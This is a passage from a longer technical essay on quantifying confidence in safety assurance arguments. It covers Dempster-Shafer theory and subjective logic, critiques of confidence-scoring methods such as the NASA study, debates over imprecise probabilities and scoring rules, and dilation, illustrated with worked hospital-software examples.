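An "anything else" state lumps together events that engineers can't tell apart in advance. Dempster–Shafer theory generalizes this by letting people give weight to any group of possibilities without dividing that weight among the members. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Several research groups have since used it to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves.

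### Weight on sets of possibilities

Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the example of a system failure that any of three components could have caused. An expert assigns 0.3 to component A and knows nothing about B and C. A common practice in probability theory is to split the remaining 0.7 equally, which gives B and C 0.35 each, a very exact claim about components the expert knows nothing about. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the expert can assign the 0.7 to "B or C" without dividing it between them. If the expert has some evidence for A but none against it, the 0.7 belongs on "A, B or C" instead.

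These weights, called masses, add up to 1. Writing m for mass, every event A gets two numbers:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie entirely inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

The belief in A, Bel, is the mass that definitely supports A, and its plausibility, Pl, is the mass that doesn't rule A out. Plausibility equals 1 minus the belief in "not A", so the two behave like a lower and an upper probability.

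For the hospital viewer's next session, suppose the engineer puts a mass of 0.90 on "right picture", 0.05 on "right or wrong picture" and 0.05 on all three outcomes together. The right picture then has belief 0.90 and plausibility 1, a crash has 0 and 0.05, and a wrong picture has 0 and 0.10. These are the same bounds that the credal set gave, but neither the masses nor the intervals alone show that a wrong picture is at least as probable as a crash.

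The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed a version of Dempster–Shafer theory called subjective logic. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with b + d + u = 1, and it corresponds to the probability interval from b to b + u. The engineer thought that the specification was wrong with a probability between 0.005 and 0.05, so the opinion on the claim that it is right has b = 0.95, d = 0.005 and u = 0.045, which gives an interval from 0.95 to 0.995.

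Subjective logic can also turn test records into opinions. After r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eight successes and no failures give a belief of b = 0.8 and an uncertainty of u = 0.2. To get a single number, people add a share of the uncertainty, by default half, to the belief, which gives 0.9. A uniform prior gives the same prediction, so reducing the interval to one number this way brings back that prior's drawbacks.

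### Dempster's rule when two sources agree

Dempster's rule combines the masses from two independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and gives the product to the possibilities that the two sets share. If they share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict, which adds up to K, and rescales the rest:

m(C) = (the sum of m1(A) × m2(B) over all A and B whose overlap is exactly C) / (1 − K)

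Suppose a design review assigns 0.80 to "the model is right" and the remaining 0.20 to "right or wrong", meaning undecided. A trial on real machines assigns 0.60 and 0.40 to the same two options. Multiplying each of the review's numbers by each of the trial's gives 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. The first three products support the claim, so belief rises to 0.92 and the interval is 0.92 to 1. The sources don't conflict, because neither provides any evidence against the model.

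When there is no evidence against the claim, Dempster's rule multiplies the doubts, 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, and assumes independence, as the diversity formula does. If two reviewers each had an opinion of 0.80 after reading the same test report, the rule would wrongly give 0.96. Under a later rule for sources that may overlap, combining an opinion with itself leaves it unchanged.

### Zadeh's two doctors

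In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh described a case in which Dempster's rule seems to go badly wrong. One doctor gives a brain tumour a probability of 0.99 and meningitis 0.01. A second, equally reliable doctor gives concussion 0.99 and meningitis 0.01. The doctors agree only on meningitis, which gets a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Everything else is conflict, so K = 0.9999. After rescaling, the belief in meningitis is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, so the rule treats meningitis as certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

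This result is correct if both doctors are completely reliable. The first gave concussion a probability of exactly 0 and the second gave a tumour exactly 0, so meningitis is the only diagnosis that neither ruled out. But few people who write 0 mean that something is impossible, and the conflict of 0.9999, which Dempster's rule discards, suggests that at least one doctor is mistaken.

The main repairs differ in how they handle the conflict. Sentz and Ferson survey all the repairs in the table and several others. The discounting row assumes a 10% chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, so it moves 10% of each doctor's mass to "any of the three" before applying Dempster's rule.

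| Rule | Treatment of conflict | Tumour | Meningitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discard it and rescale | 0 | 1 |
| Discounting by 10% | Allow for unreliable sources first | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Yager | Move it to "any of the three" | 0 to 0.9999 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Dubois and Prade | Move it to "one or the other" | 0 to 0.99 | 0.0001 to 0.02 |
| Averaging | Average the two opinions | 0.495 | 0.01 |

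The results for concussion are the same as for a tumour. A small allowance for unreliable doctors removes the strange result. Another repair, by Philippe Smets, assigns the conflicting weight to "none of these", a sign that the list of possibilities may be incomplete. This might suit an engineer who worries that a model is missing states.

The belief in meningitis ranges from 0.0001 to 1 across the table, although the doctors' figures never change. An engineer therefore has to decide how reliable the sources are before choosing a rule. Brodzik and Enders show in *A Case of Combination of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that when evidence conflicts, the masses from Dempster's rule can differ from the corresponding probabilities. This means engineers can't assume that the combined interval contains the right probability when sources conflict, even mildly.

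### The NASA study

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA, and they published a journal version in 2017. Six of the techniques use Dempster–Shafer theory, Jøsang's opinions or a related method called evidential reasoning. Five use Bayesian networks and one uses weighted averages. For each technique, they tried to reproduce the published example and then changed it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for variation.

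Graydon and Holloway's clearest case concerns a formal proof. They applied a method by Ayoub and colleagues, which rates how far the evidence for each claim is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain, to a system with 21 hazards. The method uses Dempster's rule where several pieces of evidence support the same claim, and a weighted average where claims cover different parts of the conclusion. Formal verification supports the claim that the designers have eliminated the first 20 hazards, with the evidence for each elimination rated 0.80 sufficient, 0.10 insufficient and 0.10 uncertain. A fault tree (a diagram of how failures could combine) and testing support the claim that the last hazard is rare enough.

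They then supposed that somebody had entered the premises of one proof wrongly, so that it didn't show what it was meant to. They cut that proof's sufficiency to 0.05 and raised its insufficiency to 0.90. In another variant, all the proofs are good, but according to operating records the last hazard occurs far more often than the limit allows. A third variant keeps the bad proof and merges 19 of the other hazards into one.

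| Variant | Belief that all hazards are under control | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence good | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| One proof worthless | 0.765 | 0.861 |
| Records contradict one claim | 0.777 | 0.873 |
| One proof worthless, 19 hazards merged | 0.555 | 0.630 |

The method would accept the system in the first three rows, because uncertainty is small compared with belief. But the main claim is that every hazard is under control, and its lower probability can't be higher than the lower probability for any single hazard. With the worthless proof, the main claim's lower probability is at most 0.05, but the method gives 0.765. The error comes from averaging, which lets 20 good claims outweigh a bad one. Averaging would also mislead the hospital, whose belief in the proof tool, the specification and the model averages 0.95, while the safe lower limit for all three being right is 0.849.

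The last row shows the effect of merging hazards, which is an arbitrary choice. The system and the evidence are the same as in the second row, yet the belief falls from 0.765 to 0.555 because the bad proof now counts for a third of the average. Graydon and Holloway give the belief as 0.079, which is the total for three hazards divided by 21 instead of 3. They claim that merging hazards reverses the decision, but with the corrected figure the method would still accept the system. Their objection holds in a weaker form, since a change of labels still lowers the belief by 0.21, which is a large drop.

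According to the study, a method by Cyra and Górski errs in the opposite direction because one of its rules multiplies beliefs. In an example with 20 hazards, the researchers assumed certainty that four were controlled, very high confidence for 13 and high confidence for three. The method gave a rating of only "very low confidence" that the system was acceptable. It gave the same rating when there was almost no support for the control of one hazard and certainty about the rest.

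This second counterexample is weaker. If 20 independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.12. Such ratings therefore imply low confidence if they stand for probabilities. The problem may be that people who say "high confidence" mean much less doubt than the method assumes.

Another counterexample concerns the questions a method asks, not its mathematics. A method by Nair and colleagues rates a list of hazards by asking, among other things, whether a different person checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competency. The list could therefore earn very high confidence even if two incompetent engineers wrote and checked it separately, as long as their incompetence was on record. The Bayesian networks had problems too. In one, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the list of hazards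 was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%.

### Missing evidence that the methods work

Graydon and Holloway mainly object that hardly anyone has tested whether the methods give trustworthy results. They found two empirical studies for the 12 techniques, both of evidential methods. They don't claim that the underlying theories are wrong.

In the first study, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge simple arguments. When students assessed the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the rating scale. Their answers differed from the method's results by about the same amount, 0.66 to 1.10 steps. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had set the method's parameters using the same data, and they tested only agreement with the students, who may have been wrong. In the second study, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that Nair's method would lead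 to more accurate assessments, and the other eight were neutral. These were opinions, and none of the experts had data on accuracy.

The researchers propose three tests:

- Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results.
- Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should score about the same.
- Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents.

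The third is the most convincing but also the hardest to run, because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a few counterexamples can't show how often a method goes wrong in ordinary use, but they argue that the people who propose a method have to show that it works. They reject the reply that an imperfect number is better than none, since readers may trust a precise-looking figure more than an equally untested verbal judgement. The interval of 0.765 to 0.861 for the system with the worthless proof is misleading at both ends, even though an interval looks less exact than a single number.

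### Checking the logic before the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods try to judge whether the argument is sound, weigh the objections to it, and measure its strength all at once. In Assurance 2.0, judging soundness and weighing objections come before any calculation. Nobody would accept a claim with a confidence of 0.05 as true, so the argument with the worthless proof would go back for correction. Bloomfield and Rushby consider Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic "ill-suited" to their approach, because the calculation only has to measure the strength of a sound argument.

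Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their formulas are also insensitive to one weak subclaim among many. The soundness check therefore has to find the weak subclaim, and it does so only if the weakness is obvious. Suppose reviewers accept 21 claims as true, with a confidence of 0.99 in 20 of them and 0.60 in the other. An equal-weight average gives 0.97, while the probability that all 21 are true is at most 0.60. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assigning numbers helps to reveal claims that are only weakly true. This works if somebody reads the individual figures, but the average hides them. The two also recommend the product of the confidences and the sum of the doubts as supplementary warnings, and either would reveal the problem here.

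The reply therefore answers the objection only for weaknesses that reviewers already recognise. Reviewers still have to find the others, such as a wrongly entered premise. In the NASA study's example, the proof scored 0.05 because the assessor knew about the mistake. Before anyone noticed it, the same proof would have scored 0.80 in Ayoub's method and would probably have passed the soundness check as well. Bloomfield and Rushby support their approach with worked examples, which Graydon and Holloway consider insufficient evidence. The approach still needs a trial to test whether reviewers find planted errors and whether different teams reach the same verdict.

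They are more persuasive about how people divide up hazards. They call that counterexample contrived because a partition should follow natural divisions, and add that splitting one test campaign into ten lowers the confidence in each part. Weighting hazards by risk is a more general answer. If the hazard that replaces 19 others also takes on their combined weight, 19/21, the belief stays at 0.765 however the engineers draw the boundaries. But even with risk weights, the worthless proof still barely affects the average.

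### True, false or uncertain

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, a conference paper mainly from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) take no side on the merits of the quantitative methods. They object that a number doesn't show how people arrived at it, and that using it in a calculation loses information about the strength of the knowledge behind it. The same objection applies to the two ends of an interval.

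One proposal gives each claim one of three values: true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, meaning that the evidence points clearly in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy, and the methods are sound. A claim without such support can still count as an assumption if somebody can enforce it, or detect when it stops holding and respond. Otherwise it is uncertain. A conclusion that needs several claims is uncertain if one of them is uncertain and the others are true. If the justification for a step isn't true, the step's conclusion is also uncertain, whatever the values of its subclaims.

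The example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. Tests show that it finds as many cracks as experts do in the same pictures. But experts might find more when they inspect the structure in person, and nobody knows with much confidence whether they do. The main claim, that the tool is as good as a close-up inspection, is therefore uncertain despite the good test results. Strong claims can't mask a weak one here, unlike in the case of the 21 hazards.

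The method's drawback is that it can't rank systems. "Uncertain" works like the vacuous interval, so one open question at the bottom of the argument, minor or serious, leaves the main claim at 0 to 1. Hafver and colleagues are content with this because they think that while uncertainties remain, nobody should accept the argument and the assessor should keep refining it. "True", by contrast, hides a doubt of a few per cent. If the hospital decided that it had strong knowledge of the specification, its doubt of up to 0.05 would vanish from the result. Hafver and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on real cases.

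They also give a probabilistic version of their rule. If the subclaims support the conclusion with probability P(A) and the justification holds with probability P(B), then

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

where 0.5 stands for complete ignorance. They warn against using this formula, because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. With P(A) = 0.95 and P(B) = 0.90, it gives 0.905. An interval avoids the invented 0.5. If the justification fails, the conclusion could have any probability from 0 to 1, so P(C) lies between 0.855 and 0.955.

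## Is an interval more honest than a single number?

The 0.5 in that formula stands for complete ignorance, but it looks the same as the 0.5 for a coin known to be fair. Defenders of intervals think a report should show this difference, and that an engineer who gives a single number without good evidence overstates what they know. Critics reply that an interval's endpoints are exact numbers too, that a more detailed precise model can do the same job, and that a wide interval is very hard to prove wrong.

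### The argument from evidence

The philosopher James Joyce argues that a belief should be exactly as definite as the evidence behind it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, illustrate this with an urn of ten balls. Someone knows only that three are red, so the chance of drawing a red ball could be anything from 0.3 to 1. Choosing a single probability such as 0.65 would require a reason to rule out an urn with only three red balls, or one with ten, and the person has no such reason. Joyce treats the width of the interval as a rough measure of how unspecific the evidence is.

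Isaac Levi distinguished imprecision, where a person has an exact probability that nobody has measured well, from indeterminacy, where the evidence gives the person no reason to hold any one value. Doubt about a specification is usually indeterminate. The hospital's engineer gave a range of 0.005 to 0.05, and longer questioning would not uncover an exact probability within it, such as the midpoint of 0.0275.

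Peter Walley lists several situations that call for an interval, including ignorance of the process behind an event, experts who contradict each other, and evidence that loses value with age. The hospital, for example, may not know how often engineers misread what surgeons need, two reviewers may disagree, and a review from before the hospital bought new scanners is weaker evidence about today's scans.

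Suppose the hospital is choosing between two viewers, and the developers of each put the probability of specification error at 0.05. For viewer A, surgeons reviewed the specification at length, and 20 of the last 400 specifications reviewed this way turned out to be wrong. For viewer B, an engineer guessed 0.05 when pressed for a figure. With intervals, viewer A might get 0.03 to 0.07, provided that its specification resembles the earlier 400, and viewer B might get 0 to 0.40, because the engineer has no evidence against values far above 0.05. The intervals also help the hospital decide where to spend money on another review, which could change B's figure a great deal but A's hardly at all.

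An interval can still include probabilities that the evidence rules out. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe a coin found near a factory that makes only two kinds of trick coin, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 contains 0.5, which is not the chance of heads for either kind, so Joyce and others would accept just the two values as the state of belief. Specification error may have the same pattern. If the probability of error is 0.01 when the developers understood the surgeons and 0.20 when they misunderstood them, a reader needs to know about both cases, not just the range between them.

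### The endpoints are exact numbers too

An engineer who can't justify 0.05 over 0.04 seems no better able to justify an upper limit of 0.40 over 0.39. Sometimes the evidence fixes an endpoint, as the three red balls fix the 0.3, but for a specification someone has to choose the endpoint.

Small changes to an interval's endpoints matter, and a decision can depend on an endpoint just as much as on a single estimate. The upper limit on the hospital's total doubt is a sum, so raising the specification's upper end from 0.05 to 0.08 raises that limit from 0.151 to 0.181.

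A better reply is that an endpoint only has to be a safe bound. An engineer who wavers between 0.05 and 0.06 can report 0.06 as the upper end without claiming that it is exactly right, whereas a best estimate rounded up for safety is no longer a best estimate. Rounding outward widens the interval, though, and an engineer who does it too freely ends up with 0 to 1, which gives no information.

Some philosophers conclude that both kinds of model are idealisations. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2017) argues that our degrees of belief are often somewhat vague, and that precise and imprecise probabilities represent two different aspects of them. He combines both in one model. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) accepts that nobody with a large, complicated body of evidence about an election should have a probability of exactly 0.63451. But she thinks this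 doesn't commit anyone to a set of probabilities, because it may be unsettled what attitude the person has.

Given this objection, people should read the endpoints as approximate. But 0 to 0.40 is still a better report for viewer B than 0.05, because the hospital could tell that the estimate is a guess even if the 0.40 were off by 0.1 either way.

### A probability distribution over probabilities

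A defender of precise probabilities can also distinguish the two viewers with a second-order probability, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of another probability. Here the unknown value is the share of wrong specifications among those produced in the same way. A common choice is the beta distribution, which behaves like a record of past cases. Viewer A's record could be 20 wrong and 380 right. Viewer B's engineer knows much less, so B's record could be as weak as 1 wrong and 19 right.

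| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of specification error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Range holding the middle 90% of the distribution | 0.033 to 0.069 | 0.003 to 0.146 |
| Average after one more similar specification proves wrong | 0.052 | 0.095 |

The distribution gives more information than an interval. It shows which values in the range are more probable, it can be updated with new cases, and its average can be used directly to calculate expected cost. It also allows predictions about many systems at once. If the share of wrong specifications is known to be 0.05 and errors are independent, the probability that more than 10 of the next 100 are wrong is about 0.01. Under the distribution for viewer B it is about 0.13, although the probability that any single specification is wrong is still 0.05.

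All of this depends on the shape of the distribution, and the engineer who guessed 0.05 has no better evidence for the shape than for the number. Schoenfield describes a "mystery coin" whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.95. Treating all these chances as equally likely gives an average of 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. Joyce rejects this, because someone who settles on 0.5 behaves as if they had a reason to exclude the other chances.

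Treating all values as equally likely is not neutral either, because the result depends on how the engineer describes the range. Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, a chapter on validating computer simulations, points out that if the speed at which ice falls through a cloud is uniformly distributed, the time it stays there is not. The same happens with specification error. If every probability from 0.005 to 0.05 is equally likely, the average is 0.0275. But the engineer could describe the same range as one wrong specification in every N, with N between 20 and 200. If every N is equally likely, the average probability is about 0.013.

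Uniform distributions also make extreme results look rare. If the engineer draws each of the hospital's three doubts independently and uniformly from its interval and adds them up, the total exceeds 0.14 in only about 1.4% of draws, though the evidence gives no reason to think such totals unlikely. Bradley quotes the engineers Oberkampf and Helton, who warn against drawing such conclusions when only the inputs' ranges are known.

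A single number and an interval can both mislead when the model behind them is wrong. Bradley and three colleagues compared a simple chaotic system with a model of it whose error at each step was below one in a thousand. After about eight steps, all the forecasts from slightly different starting points could fall below 0.5 while all the true results were above it. A distribution fitted to those forecasts would be badly wrong, and so would an interval from the lowest forecast to the highest.

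For a single decision with no chance to learn more, the distributions for viewers A and B both reduce to a probability of 0.05, so a hospital that minimises expected cost treats the viewers alike. Defenders of precise probabilities accept this. They think the quality of evidence matters only because it affects what further evidence might change. Defenders of intervals think a cautious hospital may prefer A even if no more evidence is coming. The dispute is therefore partly about how to act, and the philosopher Adam Elga argues that no rule for deciding with intervals is adequate.

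### How to score a single number

Honesty can also mean reporting what one believes, and strictly proper scoring rules are a well-tested way to reward this when the report is a single number. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the truth is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

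The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes that the probability is p and reports q,

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. An engineer who believes that the probability of specification error is 0.05 expects a penalty of 0.0475 for reporting 0.05, and 0.0491 for reporting 0.01 to reassure the hospital. If the penalty were the distance from the truth instead of its square, the engineer would expect 0.095 for reporting 0.05 and only 0.05 for reporting 0, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

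Accuracy-centred philosophers such as Joyce use such scores for a different purpose, to measure how close beliefs are to the truth. They think the rules of rational belief all derive from the aim of being close to the truth.

### Why these scores fail for intervals

The obvious ways to extend the Brier score to intervals all fail. This table gives the penalty if the specification is right, then the penalty if it is wrong.

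| Value that the rule scores | Report: 0.05 | Report: 0 to 0.10 | Report: 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.0025 / 0.9025 | 0.0025 / 0.9025 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Most accurate value in the interval | 0.0025 / 0.9025 | 0 / 0.81 | 0 / 0 |
| Least accurate value in the interval | 0.0025 / 0.9025 | 0.01 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Scoring an interval by its midpoint gives an engineer no reason to choose between reporting 0.05 and reporting 0 to 0.10. If the score uses the most accurate value in the interval, no report can beat the vacuous interval from 0 to 1. If it uses the least accurate value, any single number inside the interval scores at least as well as the whole interval, whatever the truth.

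In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, strictly proper scoring rule with real-number scores exists for lower and upper probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give a more general version. They assume that the penalty is a single number, depends only on the report and the truth, and is similar for similar intervals. They also assume that if one report is at least as accurate as another whatever the truth, anyone who considers the second rational must also consider the first rational. These assumptions conflict with "strict immodesty", the requirement that a rational person regard only their own belief as rational.

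The proof for a single event is short:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 0.10 and change it gradually, to 0 to 0.20, then 0.05 to 0.20, then 0.05 to 0.10, and back to 0 to 0.10.
2. The penalty if the specification is wrong changes smoothly along the way and ends where it began. It must therefore take the same value for two different intervals on this loop.
3. Compare the penalties of those two intervals if the specification is right. One of them is no higher than the other, so one interval is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
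4. A person who holds the other interval must then regard both as rational, which contradicts strict immodesty.

Single numbers avoid this problem because they lie on a line, and a path along a line can't return to its start without passing through the same numbers again. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that allowing infinite penalties doesn't solve the problem, and that a discontinuous rule would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. Their theorem also covers the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory.

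Schoenfield reaches a related result by assuming instead that accuracy runs from 0 to 1, that the measure behaves sensibly and continuously for single numbers, and that no belief that obeys the laws of probability is dominated, meaning that no alternative is more accurate in some case without being less accurate in another. Then for every interval for one event, some single number is exactly as accurate whether or not the event happens. Because the scores of single numbers vary continuously between 0 and 1, some number must match the interval's score if the event happens. If their scores differed when it doesn't happen, one would dominate the other, which the assumptions forbid. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that, under their own assumptions, this number always lies within the interval.

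So someone who cares only about accuracy is never required to hold an interval, because a single number would do just as well. Schoenfield extends the argument to accuracy scores that aren't numbers, but only for intervals centred on 0.5, such as the one for the mystery coin, so it doesn't cover a range like 0 to 0.10. She also argues that if people must match their beliefs to known chances, accuracy-centred philosophers should not even permit the intervals that defenders recommend for the mystery coin.

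### Replies to the scoring results

Joyce rejects the assumption that the accuracy of an interval is a single number. If a belief is indeterminate, its distance from the truth may be indeterminate too, so the interval from 0 to 0.10 would have a range of penalties. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think he gives up too much. A person with several precise beliefs, some accurate and some not, also has no obvious overall accuracy, yet many arguments for ordinary probability rest on numerical accuracy scores.

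Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to drop strict immodesty. In their view, a rational person should not consider their own belief defective but can accept that other beliefs are rational too. Accuracy is also separate from evidence. They compare a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton-chop whiskers with someone who thinks that every nineteenth-century president had them. Both are equally accurate about Arthur, but the historian has better evidence. Similarly, the figures for viewers A and B could earn identical scores, and the hospital would still have good reason to want to know which came from a review.

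This reply seems right for assurance, where people need to know what an estimate rests on. But it gives up the common defence that intervals are closer to the truth. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* concludes that only some accuracy measures, combined with some decision rules, support using intervals.

Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, also object that accuracy scores that treat an interval and a number as equivalent make it rational to switch between the two without new evidence. An engineer could then report 0.05 on Monday and 0 to 0.10 on Tuesday, having learned nothing new about the system. The alternative they propose never permits arbitrary widening, though it sometimes permits a move from an interval to a single number.

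Getting honest reports may be easier than measuring accuracy. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) allows random scoring, which the impossibility results don't. Decision-makers first tell the forecaster which rules they might use to turn an interval into a decision, such as averaging it or planning for its worst case, and the score then depends on a random choice among such rules. For example, the intervals 0 to 0.10 and 0.04 to 0.06 have the same average, so they score the same under a rule that averages but differently under a rule that uses the upper end. A forecaster who doesn't know which rule will apply has a reason to get both the average and the upper end right.

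### When is an interval wrong?

A single event rarely refutes a probability. An error in viewer A's specification would be compatible with both a probability of 0.05 and an interval of 0.03 to 0.07. The vacuous interval, from 0 to 1, is compatible with every possible record, so an author who always widens the range can never be shown wrong. Whether an interval is wrong also depends on what its author meant by it, and Bradley distinguishes several meanings.

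If the endpoints are betting prices, the author of 0 to 0.10 should be willing to sell, for 0.10 euros, a ticket that pays one euro if the specification is wrong. Refusing would show that the upper end was insincere. If the interval is a model's range of answers over all permitted inputs, it is wrong whenever a permitted input gives an answer outside it, which we can check by arithmetic alone. The worst-case score for the robot crossing the road was wrong in this way. If the endpoints describe what the evidence supports, the interval is wrong when its author ignored relevant evidence. An upper end of 0.10 would be hard to defend if 30 of the same team's last 200 specifications had been wrong.

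None of these tests shows whether the estimates match reality. Forecasters check that with calibration, which compares forecasts with frequencies. About 5% of events given a probability of 0.05 should happen, for example. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) develops a version for intervals and discusses how calibration and scoring serve different goals. In the simplest version for intervals, at most about 10% of specifications given the interval 0 to 0.10 should turn out wrong.

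This is hard to check because people rarely notice specification errors. A viewer that has run for five years without complaint may still have the wrong specification, perhaps because the scans that would expose it haven't arrived yet. Counting complaints would therefore make nearly every interval look too cautious. The developers could instead draw a random sample of old specifications and pay people who had no part in writing them to check each one against what its users need.

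Suppose such an audit covers 50 specifications, each given the interval 0 to 0.10, and finds 12 wrong. If the errors are independent and each has a probability of at most 0.10, the chance of 12 or more is about 0.003, so the upper end was almost certainly too low for at least some of them. Any errors the auditors missed would strengthen this conclusion. But one misunderstanding can cause errors in many specifications from the same team. If we know nothing about how the errors depend on each other, the upper ends imply only that the expected number of errors is at most 5, which limits the probability of 12 or more to 5/12, or about 0.42. An audit is therefore much more convincing if it covers many separate teams.

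The lower end of an interval is harder to refute. If 50 specifications each had a 0.03 probability of being wrong and the errors were independent, an audit that missed nothing would still find no errors about a fifth of the time. An author can therefore raise the lower end to look careful, with little risk of correction, or raise the upper end to make the interval harder to refute. Audits should compare width as well as coverage, because when two teams' intervals both pass, the narrower ones are more useful to the hospital.

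### What the author should disclose about the endpoints

Because outcomes are so scarce, the reasons for the endpoints matter more than they would in weather forecasting, where forecasts can be checked the next day. The author should say which event the interval is about and whether each endpoint comes from a calculation, from records or from judgement. An endpoint taken from records needs its confidence level and an argument that the earlier cases resemble this one. The author should also say if they rounded an endpoint outwards for safety, because these margins add up when a reader combines several intervals.

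The author should also write down, before any audit, what finding would change each end of the interval. For the hospital's interval of 0.005 to 0.05, the engineer might explain that the upper end comes from the record of similar reviews, rounded up because the hospital has since changed its scanners. The engineer might add that the upper end would rise to 0.15 if a new reviewer found one misread requirement. The lower end might rest only on the engineer's opinion that no team gets more than 199 specifications out of 200 right. A reader can argue with these reasons, and a later audit can contradict some of them. If the engineer can't give any reason for the upper end, the interval should run to 1, because the evidence allows every value up to 1.

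## Can new evidence widen an interval or leave it unchanged?

An audit or a review gives the hospital a reason to change its interval. The standard method applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set, as conservative Bayesian inference does with its priors, and the updated distributions form the new set. A distribution drops out only if it gave the evidence a probability of 0.

More evidence doesn't always narrow the interval. Lyon imagines an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them black and the rest red or blue in unknown proportions, so the probability of drawing a blue ball is between 0 and 0.7. A trustworthy friend says the urn holds 30 to 60 blue balls, and the interval narrows to 0.3 to 0.6. An even more trustworthy friend then says the first one was lying, and the interval returns to roughly 0 to 0.7. This widening isn't odd, because the second report cancels the first. Dilation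 is odder because the interval widens whatever the new evidence turns out to be.

### A review that widens the interval either way

Suppose the hospital puts the probability that the specification is right at exactly 0.9. An automated reviewer reads the specification and answers "right" or "wrong". Its answer is correct with the same probability r whether the specification is right or wrong, but the hospital knows only that r is between 0.2 and 0.9. The value of r could be as low as 0.2 if, for example, the reviewer learned from documents that wrongly describe how surgeons work, and so tends to reject specifications that describe it correctly.

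The credal set has a distribution for each possible r, and Bayes' rule gives

P(right, after the answer "right") = 0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1(1 − r))

P(right, after the answer "wrong") = 0.9(1 − r) / (0.9(1 − r) + 0.1r)

| Reviewer's accuracy r | After "right" | After "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The hospital starts with a probability of 0.9 and ends with an interval of either 0.69 to 0.99 or 0.50 to 0.97, depending on the answer. For any single value of r, the two results average to 0.9 when weighted by how likely each answer is. The interval widens because the answer "right" raises the probability if r is above 0.5 and lowers it if r is below 0.5, and the hospital doesn't know which is the case.

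If the hospital knew that r was at least 0.5, "right" would give 0.90 to 0.99 and "wrong" would give 0.50 to 0.90, so each answer would move the belief in only one direction. Both intervals contain the original 0.9 and are wider than that single number, so they count as dilation in the loosest sense. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) use "strict dilation" only when the new interval extends beyond the old one at both ends.

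The hospital could test whether the reviewer's accuracy, r, is above or below 0.5 by giving it 20 specifications whose status the hospital already knows, half with planted errors. A reviewer with an accuracy of 0.5 would judge 16 or more correctly less than 1% of the time. The test needs both kinds of specification because a reviewer that always answered "right" would score 90% on a collection in which 90% are right, and its answers would carry no information. The hospital can also run the test after hearing the reviewer's answer. If that answer was "right" and the test shows that r is at least 0.5, the interval of 0.69 to 0.99 narrows to 0.90 to 0.99.

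### White's coin case

In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Seidenfeld and Wasserman investigated when dilation occurs. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used a coin puzzle to turn dilation into an objection to sets of probabilities. Bradley's version has a fair coin and a mystery coin whose probability of heads, x, could be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody tosses both and announces only that they landed the same way up.

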